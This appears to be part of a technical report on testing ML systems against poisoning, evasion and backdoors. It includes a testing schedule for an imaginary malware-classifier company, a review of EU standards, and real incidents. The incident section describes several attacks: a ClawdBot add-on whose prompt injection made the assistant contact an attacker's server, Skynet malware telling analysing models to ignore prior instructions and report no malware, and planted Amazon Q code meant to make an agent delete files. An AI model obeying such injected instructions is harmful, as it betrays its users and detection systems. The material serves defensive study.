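The proofs cover only changes to the training data. They don't cover an attacker who can alter all the models at once by editing the training code, or who can change the result without altering any model by editing the vote count.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, because the proof already assumes that the attacker places each poisoned example where it does the most damage. Levine and Feizi use the sum of an image's pixel values as the hash. The guarantee fails if one example can influence several parts. If a developer has a language model write ten paraphrases of every example and then hashes the paraphrases, one poisoned original could reach ten models, and a certificate for nine changes wouldn't cover even that one example.

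Such leaks are easy to overlook. Levine and Feizi started from published code that scaled images using averages over the entire training set, so every model depended slightly on every image. They corrected this by calculating the averages separately for each part of the training set.

Sharing a pre-trained component has the same effect on a larger scale. Levine and Feizi also built a version that defends against attackers who can change only labels, in which all the models share a network trained on the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, it reached 89.0% accuracy and certified half the test images against 392 altered labels. But if the attacker can alter the images too, the altered images can affect the shared network and, through it, every vote.

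The 500 tool-using models also share a component, because they are all adapters on the same downloaded model. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the downloaded model contained a backdoor, all 500 models could give the attacker's answer, and the unanimous vote would receive the largest possible certificate.

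## Scheduling checks across the development cycle

Each check described so far applies to one dataset, one set of weights or one finished product. A company that retrains its model every month gets a new dataset and new weights each time, so it has to decide which checks to repeat and what result would stop a release.

An imaginary company sells an anti-virus product that uses a classifier to label programs as malicious or harmless. Each month it collects files that customers and others have submitted, with labels from other anti-virus engines, and retrains the classifier on the last 24 months of files. A real company would need to work out its own numbers. The imaginary company writes down every pass criterion before it sees any results, because a team facing a release date can easily persuade itself that a poor result is good enough.

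### Design

The first control is a threat model. The company assumes that an evasion attacker owns the product, has extracted the classifier from it, and can change a malicious program in any way that leaves it working. A poisoning attacker can submit files but can't choose their labels. To keep the threat model realistic, the company accepts at most 100 files a month from each account and checks who the account holders are. It assumes that an attacker could still run five accounts, which gives a poisoning budget of 500 files a month.

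The training set covers 24 months, however, so a patient attacker could have 12,000 files in it. A company that tested with only one month of the attacker's files would underestimate their number by a factor of 24.

A reviewer from outside the team tries to exceed the limits and looks for routes into the training set that the threat model leaves out, such as a bulk upload tool for support staff. The design passes if the limits hold and every route has a control and a planned test. The company keeps the dated threat model and the reviewer's notes. If the reviewer finds an open route, the company closes it before collecting more data.

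### Data intake

A filter removes suspicious files from each month's submissions. To test it, the team adds 300 poisoned files to a copy of the submissions, including some designed to get past this filter. The filter passes if it misses at most eight of the 300 and removes no more than 1% of the ordinary files.

The limit is eight because the company wants to claim with 95% confidence that the filter misses less than 5% of such poison. If the true miss rate were 5%, the filter would miss 15 of the 300 on average, and the chance of eight or fewer misses would be 3.4%. The chance of nine or fewer would be 6.5%, which is more than the 5% that this confidence level allows.

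The 5% limit on the filter's miss rate depends in turn on the training stage. If the filter misses 5% of 12,000 poisoned files, 600 reach the training set. That leaves some margin if a pilot experiment showed that a backdoor needs about 1,000 files to work. If a later experiment succeeds with 500, the company has to tighten the limit even though the filter hasn't changed.

A good filter will sometimes fail a test by chance. One that misses only 2% of poisoned files has a 15% chance of failing any one test and an 86% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly tests. Repeating a failed test with new files until the filter passes would also give bad filters more chances to pass, so it is better to allow only one repeat, with 1,000 poisoned files and a limit of 38 misses. The 2% filter would almost certainly pass the repeat, while a filter that misses 5% would have about an 8% chance of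 passing at least one of the two tests.

The company keeps the list of planted files, the results, and the hash, source and date of every submission. If the filter fails, it leaves that month's submissions out of training until it repairs the filter.

The records of sources are necessary because filters miss some poisoned data. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) gives this reason, warning that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)".

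### Training

During training, the company limits the total weight of any one account's files in the loss. It tests this limit and the filter together by planting 12,000 files at the intake and training ten models on the resulting data. The planted files are harmless programs that share an unusual feature. An attacker would plant such files hoping that the classifier learns to treat the feature as a sign of harmlessness, so that adding it to malware gets the malware through.

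The controls pass if adding the feature to malicious programs raises the share the classifier misses by no more than two percentage points over models trained on clean data. This must hold for all ten models, and the attack must also work with the controls switched off.

If all ten models pass, the chance that the same attack would succeed in another training run could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Monthly retraining brings the total to 120 runs after a year, and if none fails, the bound drops to about 2.5%. This figure is somewhat optimistic because each month's training set shares most of its files with the previous month's. The calculation also assumes that the controls, the training code and the kind of data stay the same, so the count starts again after a major change to any of them.

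The company records the code version, settings, random seeds and hashes of the data and weights so that another team can repeat the run. ETSI's guide to an earlier version of the standard suggests an alert whenever someone changes the weights outside the automated process. If the trial fails, the company holds the new model back until it finds out why. The company also scans the weights for backdoors, but a clean scan is not strong enough evidence to pass the model.

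### Testing before release

Adversarial training is the main control against evasion. The team tests it on 400 recent malicious programs kept out of training, with full access to the classifier and up to 1,000 altered versions of each program. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels any altered version "harmless" and that version still does its damage when run on an isolated machine.

Running all 400,000 versions for two minutes each would take one machine about 555 days. The team therefore tests versions on the classifier first and runs only the ones it misclassifies. If one of those is broken, the search continues.

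The model passes if the attack succeeds on at most 66 of the 400 programs and the model flags at most 10 of 100,000 harmless programs. The first limit gives 95% confidence that the attack's true success rate is below 20%.

Comparing the new model with the previous one can reveal a decline that this limit misses. Suppose the attack succeeded against last month's model on 46 of 400 programs and succeeds against the new one on 58 of the same 400, and both models pass. If the two months had used different programs, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 10% of the time. Because the programs are the same, the team can compare the results program by program. Suppose 20 programs newly evade the classifier and eight that used to evade it no longer do. If the models were equally robust, 20 or more of these 28 changes would be new evasions only 1.8% of the time, so the new model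 is probably weaker.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss gradual poisoning. If an attacker makes the classifier one percentage point worse each month, each monthly comparison will show only a small drop, but the classifier will be 12 points worse after a year. The team therefore compares each new model with January's as well, using January's programs.

The company keeps the test programs, the attack code, every successful version and the hash of the model tested. If the new model fails, customers keep the old one. This also carries a risk, because the old model was not trained on the latest malware and may miss more ordinary malware than skilled attackers would get past the new one. The plan should specify in advance who may approve a release after a failed test, on what grounds, and for how long.

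### Release and withdrawal

The company signs the finished model and releases it to 1% of customers two days before everyone else. The product must refuse any file whose hash differs from that of the tested model. Once a quarter, the team also practises returning to an earlier model, which it must do within an hour to pass. It keeps logs of the release and of each practice. If the signature check or the small release shows a problem, the company stops the wider release.

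The early customers' results also need a limit that triggers action. In ETSI's fraud-detection example, a 20% jump in fraud alerts starts an investigation. The team then isolates the recent training data, finds anomalies in it and goes back to an earlier model.

Going back one month isn't always enough. Suppose the company discovers in June that an account has been submitting poison since March. Every model from March to June was trained on its files, so the latest unaffected model is February's, which wasn't trained on the last four months of new malware. With good records, the company can instead delete the account's files and retrain on the rest. It then has to test the retrained model like any other release.

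### Which changes void earlier results

A test result belongs to the version that the team tested. The table shows what the company has to repeat after common changes.

| Change | Results that no longer apply | Results that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New monthly data, same training code | Evasion tests, proofs and scans of the old weights | Planted-poison trials, if the new data is similar |
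| New source of files | Filter tests and planted-poison trials | Evasion tests of the model already in use |
| New training code or settings | All tests of the old weights, and planted-poison trials | Filter tests |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | All tests of the original weights | Checks of the original data, but not of the customer's files |
| Compression | All tests of the uncompressed weights | Filter tests and data records |
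| New alarm threshold or file unpacker | Evasion and false-alarm rates for the product | Scans of the classifier's weights |

Changes to the system around the model are easy to overlook because the model's weights and their hash stay the same. Suppose the classifier gives each program a score from 0 to 1, and the product raises an alarm above 0.90. If the company raises the threshold to 0.95 to reduce false alarms, malware that scores 0.92 gets through, and the evasion figures measured at the old threshold are too favourable.

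A change to a model can invalidate a test it passed without fixing a problem that an earlier test found. For example, fine-tuning a downloaded component that has a backdoor changes its weights but may leave the backdoor in place. The company should assume the backdoor is still there until a new test shows otherwise.

When researchers publish a stronger attack, the results of an old evasion test remain accurate for the old attack but become less useful for judging how the product would fare against current attackers. A correct proof remains valid for the same weights and budget. The plan therefore needs new attacks as well as repeated old ones, perhaps a new adaptive attack by outside experts every six months and after any change to the defence.

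### Backdoors that appear after quantization

The company quantizes its classifier so that it runs quickly on customers' computers. This rounds the weights, which can change a decision. Suppose a program has two features, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and the classifier calls it malicious when

0.74*a* − 0.76*b* + 0.1

is positive. If the company rounds the two weights to the nearest multiple of 0.5, this becomes

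0.5*a* − *b* + 0.1.

The two versions give the same result for three of the four possible inputs. When both features are present, the original score is 0.08 but the rounded score is −0.4, so the quantized classifier labels the program harmless.

Here the disagreement is accidental, but an attacker who controls the weights can create one deliberately. Many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantized weights, so the attacker can choose a set that behaves well in tests but rounds to a model with a working backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* demonstrated the attack with standard conversion tools. The trigger had almost no effect on the full-precision models but worked after conversion.

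The company is most exposed through the components it downloads, because someone who only submits files has much less control over the exact weights. The remedy is to quantize first, then run the evasion tests and backdoor scans on the file customers will receive. If the company ships three versions for different devices, it has to test all three. Comparing the quantized model's answers with the original's on ordinary files is useful for catching accidental errors, but not backdoors.

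### What the standards and laws require

ETSI requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment. They must also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so the anti-virus company can't rely on test results published with a downloaded component. When they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, they must repeat their data checks. For training data from public sources, they must document where it came from and how they obtained it, and ETSI recommends recording at least the address and the date.

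ETSI recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and repeating the full security test after a "major" update. It doesn't define "major", and a routine monthly retrain might not qualify. But the company still releases the retrained model, so the requirement to test before release appears to cover it.

A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess whether a developer meets these requirements. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That month ETSI also published TS 104 008, a method for continuously auditing systems that change over time, as reported in CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026).

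The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in employment or law enforcement. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. CEN/CENELEC wrote the draft standard prEN 18282 to support this article. The draft's verification clause has headings for life cycle triggers, poisoning resistance testing, adversarial testing, attacker knowledge assumptions and acceptance criteria. The anti-virus company's plan covers much the same subjects.

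The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 15 July. In October 2025, all but one of the standards requested for high-risk systems were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which has since been updated. ISO/IEC 27090, a planned international standard on threats to AI systems, was also still a draft when CEN/CENELEC cited it in May 2026.

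The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Companies that follow it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The Commission asked for the standard to cover test procedures before, during and after development, including how often to run them (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). Companies can therefore expect to need a testing schedule even before the cybersecurity standard is ready.

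EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). If a developer retrains such a system every month, coverage may depend on whether regulators consider new weights a significant design change.

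An ordinary malware classifier probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, though a company may choose to follow prEN 18282 anyway. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to affect such a classifier. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) lists anti-virus software among the higher-risk products the drafts cover, and manufacturers have until the end of 2027 to comply.

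### Should a standard set the pass mark?

EN 304 223 sets no numerical threshold for attack success or for the share of poisoned data that a filter may miss. It requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks but does not specify how strong the attacks should be. The 20% jump in the guide is an example.

CEN/CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but a heading such as "Acceptance criteria" could cover either fixed numbers or instructions for choosing them. Instructions seem more likely, since according to the introduction, effectiveness depends on circumstances and developers can use alternative measures if they justify them. DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft from €149.80. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns a related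 complaint, that outsiders can't easily follow how these standards are developed.

The best argument for a common threshold is that a criterion fixed in advance can still be lenient. The imaginary company lets up to 66 of 400 malicious programs evade its classifier. A competitor might allow only four, yet both could truthfully tell customers that their products had passed. A common threshold would make those claims comparable and give small companies a definite target.

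A legal limit on attack success gives developers a reason to test with weak attacks. The agent defence MELON stopped the fixed attack but not the adaptive search, so it would have passed or failed a 5% limit depending on which attack the tester used. A single number also can't suit every task. A minimum of 90% accuracy under attack would exclude every CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench's best-known list. A minimum of 70% would admit one that fails on more than a quarter of the images, which might be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for steering a car.

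Standards bodies could more usefully specify test conditions, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the sample size and the confidence level. Developers would then choose their own limits on attack success and publish them with the results. An ETSI document on security testing, summarised in KIOS's *certification and evaluation*, already treats the stopping condition as something to specify alongside the verdict.

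Fixed thresholds would make more sense if an independent laboratory attacked every product the same way, since a developer could no longer pass by choosing a weak attack. The laboratory would have to keep developing new attacks, though, because developers would soon train their models against the old ones.

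## How tested attacks differ from real ones

A product that passes all these tests has withstood the attacks its testers thought of. Real attackers usually have limited time and less access than the testers assumed, but they may also try attacks that no tester considered. Test results can therefore understate or overstate how well a product resists attacks in use.

### Evasion in a phishing detector's logs

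PGD and many other standard attacks need a model's gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether criminals use gradients too. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no evidence of an incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate trusted sites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so experts had to judge them by hand.

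Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training set. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion tricks that are decades old. The project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The case is also in *ATLAS* (2020), a database of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, still updates. According to MITRE, the attackers altered brand logos by hand. This fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages.

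This is good evidence that simple tricks work against a single model, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the researchers looked at pages that had left the detector uncertain. A strong attack makes a classifier confident in the wrong answer, so the experts would not have seen a page that used one. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues end by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

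*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, argues that the most practical attacks are changes made without any knowledge of the model. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks give too little protection to justify their drawbacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can do without gradients by trying nearby variants at random and keeping the best one.

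In the linear model from earlier sections, an attacker who sees only the score can change one input value at a time and keep each change that lowers the score. This produces the same successful input as PGD, (0.48, 0.52), with at most two queries per value. A gradient attack in a test can therefore stand in for an attacker who uses trial and error, if the real system returns scores and allows enough queries. For a large image, changing one value at a time would take far more queries than the black-box attacks described earlier.

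### Costs and surrounding software

Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

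If a query costs a tenth of a cent, the 288 queries that the winners saved were worth 29 cents, which pays for less than a minute of work at $20 an hour. An attacker who pays for labour might therefore prefer the method that came third, although submission times are only a rough guide to effort because teams may have started on different days. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

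The software around a model also changes what an attack can achieve. Facebook's spam detection, another of the researchers' examples, combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system's decision depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so an attacker learns little from each attempt.

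A test that lets an attacker query one layer without limit and see each answer instantly would overstate the danger to a system with several layers of defense, but it isn't obvious by how much. Suppose there are three layers and each misses 20% of attacks. Only 0.8% of attacks get past all three if their errors are independent, but 20% do if all three miss the same attacks. Testers can tell these cases apart only by attacking the complete system.

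### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that attack papers assume with the access that companies give. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI answered the study's anonymous questionnaire, which asked whether third parties could reach the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Of these people, 70 left parts of the questionnaire blank.

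Only 4.1% of participants let outsiders both submit inputs and obtain the model, which a white-box attacker needs to do. The conditions for black-box evasion held for 34.6%. The table compares the number of queries that participants allowed with the number that published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many (%) | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
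| None | 36.5 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6 | – |
| No answer | 19.1 | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on query limits that are rare in practice. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and about 24% of participants allowed more than 1,000. An attack that needed only 100 would work against slightly more, about 29%. Attacks that need only a handful of queries would work against up to another 15.5% of participants, so a tester who wants to know what most outsiders could do should include some.

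Poisoning experiments seem less realistic. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 tested attacks that altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three tested attacks that altered more. Yet 71.6% of the survey's participants said outsiders had no access to their training data.

The data is less safe than that figure suggests. About 17% of the participants who gave this answer took more than half of their data from public sources, where an attacker might change it before the company collects it. But no single attacker controls all public data. For example, the cheap purchase of expired domains described earlier covered only about 0.01% of the images in a web dataset. Experiments that poison a tenth of the data therefore overstate what most attackers could do, while those that plant 250 documents are more realistic.

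Attackers can also compromise a model without access to the participants' data. Almost half the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others, which could already contain a backdoor.

The survey probably understates outsiders' access at some companies, because participants could report only the routes they knew about. An employee who thinks the training data is closed to outsiders may have forgotten about the bulk upload tool. Participants came mostly from Europe and North America. The researchers estimated a margin of error of about six percentage points, and they found no link between participants' knowledge of security and the access outsiders had.

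### Attacks that practitioners have seen

In an earlier survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of their descriptions were not about attacks on machine learning:

| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
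| Other computer crime, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Even the five relevant replies are uncertain. Of the three reports of evasion, one described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. One report of poisoning gave no details.

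In the last example, a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, feared that automation would replace them and either stalled or sabotaged the work. These attackers needed no gradients, and a survey about outsiders' access would miss them. A developer could catch them by mixing examples with known labels into each person's work. Out of 100 such examples, someone who mislabels 3% by accident would get about three wrong, compared with about 20 for someone who mislabels a fifth on purpose.

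Another participant had seen "something kind of like a poisoning attack" that turned out to be an accident. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model did worse than the old one. Nobody could have told from the symptoms alone whether an attacker was responsible.

The figure of five in 139 can't be generalized to industry as a whole. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, including one for software that tests robustness, and some people declined because they felt they knew too little. Half the participants considered an attack in the following year unlikely or very unlikely. The most common reason participants gave for dismissing poisoning was that no outsider could reach their data.

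### Real attacks with confirmed effects

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. According to MITRE, users of the message board 4chan coordinated to attack Tay by sending it abusive messages until it wrote similar ones to other people. The damage was easy to discover because Tay posted in public, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

Tests of the launch version of the chatbot could not have revealed this fault, because the chatbot acquired it by learning after launch. Microsoft could have let one copy learn from simulated hostile users and another from ordinary users, then compared how often each copy was abusive to new people. This is the same design as a trial with planted poison, except that the poison is in conversations.

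The largest loss among these cases came from evasion. Two people used what MITRE calls a camera hijack attack to get past the face recognition of Shanghai's tax office. They set up a shell company and sent false invoices through the tax system, collecting $77 million from 2018 onwards. The security team of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reported the case.

Attackers can feed recorded or generated video into face-recognition software in place of the camera's signal. A tester who holds altered photographs in front of a real camera tests the face-recognition model, but not whether the software accepts video from another source. To test for this attack, the tester must also replace the camera's signal. Such tests have become more important since criminals began selling tools for the attack. In 2024, researchers at Cato Networks found one called ProKYC, which produces false identity documents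 and selfie videos to defeat the checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Demonstrations on products in use

In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass Cylance's anti-virus product. Its researchers had studied how the product turned a program into features and found that it relied heavily on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a file. They also found that the model had a strong bias towards one computer game, which they later identified as Rocket League. Appending strings from the game to a malicious program was enough to make the program look harmless to the model.

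According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the word "universal" and said the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". Both accounts could be correct, since another component can still stop a malicious file that the model scores as safe. The bypass's success rate against the model therefore doesn't show how many customers the malware would have infected.

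A test requiring little computation would have found the weakness. Appending text to the end of a program usually leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a developer can add strings from popular harmless software to working malware and check whether the classifier's verdict changes. Testing 400 malicious programs with strings from 500 harmless ones takes 200,000 runs of the classifier and doesn't require gradients. A test that allowed only small changes to the features would probably have missed the attack, because the attacker added a lot of text.

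Cylance also needed to repeat the attack on every edition of its product before treating the fault as fixed. Spring (2019), in a note for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes software vulnerabilities, reports that Cylance patched the fault on 21 July, three days after the disclosure. But in September, an update to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) said that the bypass still worked on the home edition. MITRE lists the case as an exercise because researchers carried it out.

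Attacks through a substitute model have also worked outside the laboratory. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's e-mail filter and used what they learned from it to write malicious e-mails that passed the live filter. Proofpoint could have run the same test by training its own substitute only on information available to outsiders.

Some attack demonstrations reach real users. In January 2026, a security researcher published an add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. The add-on contained a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command contacting the researcher's server. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run it, and the researcher used this access only to warn them. Running new add-ons on an isolated machine and recording their network connections should expose this kind of attack.

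### Attempts and unexplained cases

The best-known report of poisoning in malware detection, "VirusTotal Poisoning", is less certain than its title suggests. In 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many variants of a single program within a short time to VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. All had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite the original program automatically. Some variants would not run, but the platform still classified them in the same family.

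MITRE classes this as an incident, but in its summary it doesn't identify any model that the files harmed or any attacker whose purpose is known. Flooding a shared source with faulty examples could damage classifiers that train on it, but somebody may also have been testing the tool. To prepare for such flooding, a developer could include a few hundred variants of one file among the seeds in a filter test. Grouping similar files and running a sample of them would catch most of these variants.

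In June 2025, Check Point Research reported a malicious program called Skynet that contained instructions for any language model analysing its code. The model was to ignore its previous instructions and reply that it had found no malware. This didn't work on the models Check Point tried, and the program seemed unfinished. The report confirms that someone attempted evasion, but not that any detector failed. Developers of detectors that use language models can insert similar messages into known malware, including messages found by an adaptive search, and check that the verdicts stay the same.

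On 13 July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add code to a popular programming editor's extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The code was meant to make an AI agent delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension to customers four days later, acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn that version by 25 July. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented the code from running.

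The attacker changed the software around the model, not its training data or weights, so no test of the model would have found the attack. Running the finished extension on an isolated machine would also have shown nothing, because the attacker's code failed to execute. Stopping the attack required either reviewing the change or restricting the token so that an outsider could not make it.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported model files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with hidden code that gave an attacker control of the computer that loaded them. The site's scanner missed them because the attackers had deliberately damaged the files so that the code ran before loading failed. This code attacks the computer and need not alter any of the model's predictions. A developer who loads such a file to scan its weights for a backdoor has already run the code, so a safe check has to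 inspect the file without loading it.

Nightshade is a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn wrong associations. The number of artists who use it measures how many people want to disrupt training, but not how much they disrupt it. To measure the effect on a deployed generator, its developer would have to train a comparable model without the altered pictures.

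The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin news. If a chatbot repeats one of their claims, it may have learned the claim in training or found it in a live web search. Asking the question again with search switched off helps to show which. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search rather than from poisoned training data.

### Why incident counts are weak evidence

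Tay's failure was public, but the victim of a backdoor may see only one wrong answer among a model's ordinary mistakes. Suppose each successful poisoning attack has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public. If 20 attacks succeeded, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none became public. Even if no successful attacks were publicly known, almost 60 could have occurred without being ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level.

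Which real attacks become known also depends on who looks for them. The evidence from the phishing detector exists because a company kept its logs and let outsiders examine them. Companies have little reason to publish their failures, and more than a third of the practitioners who reported a circumvention in 2022 gave no usable description of it.

Counts can be too high as well. The reports of vehicle errors might have entered a database as evasion, although nobody knew whether an attacker was involved. MITRE's incidents include the theft of passwords for language-model services and a badly configured code store at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, neither of which is evasion or poisoning. MITRE lists the ClawdBot add-on as an exercise, although 16 real users ran it. An accurate count requires reading each entry and deciding separately whether an attack took place, whether it was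 deliberate, and whether it changed what a deployed system did.

A low count of recorded attacks is a poor reason to skip a test. The recorded cases are more useful as a source of attacks to try, since each involves a method that somebody was willing to use.

### Whether test scores predict resistance in use

Neither the phishing study nor the two surveys compared a product's test scores with how often real attackers got past it. Such a study would have to test several products with the same attacks before release, then follow the products for a year or more.

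To compare how well products resist real attacks, a study would need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because popular products attract more attacks. Suppose attackers try to evade product A 1,000 times and succeed 10% of the time, and try to evade product B 100 times and succeed 20% of the time. A suffers 100 evasions and B only 20, although A is more resistant.

Successful attacks are even harder to find. If one in 10,000 files that a product labels harmless is malicious, researchers would have to inspect about three million randomly chosen files to find 300 missed attacks. It takes less work to wait until other companies identify new malware, then check which products had earlier labelled it harmless. But this leaves out malware that every product missed, which may include the most skilful attacks.

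These cases give some reason to expect that a score for the model alone would poorly predict what happens in use. In the phishing detector, changed logos defeated one model, but the whole system still caught the pages. In the tax office case, the attackers succeeded by controlling what the camera software received. A test of the complete product that includes simple manual tricks as well as automated search seems more likely to predict real results, because it covers more of what these attackers did.
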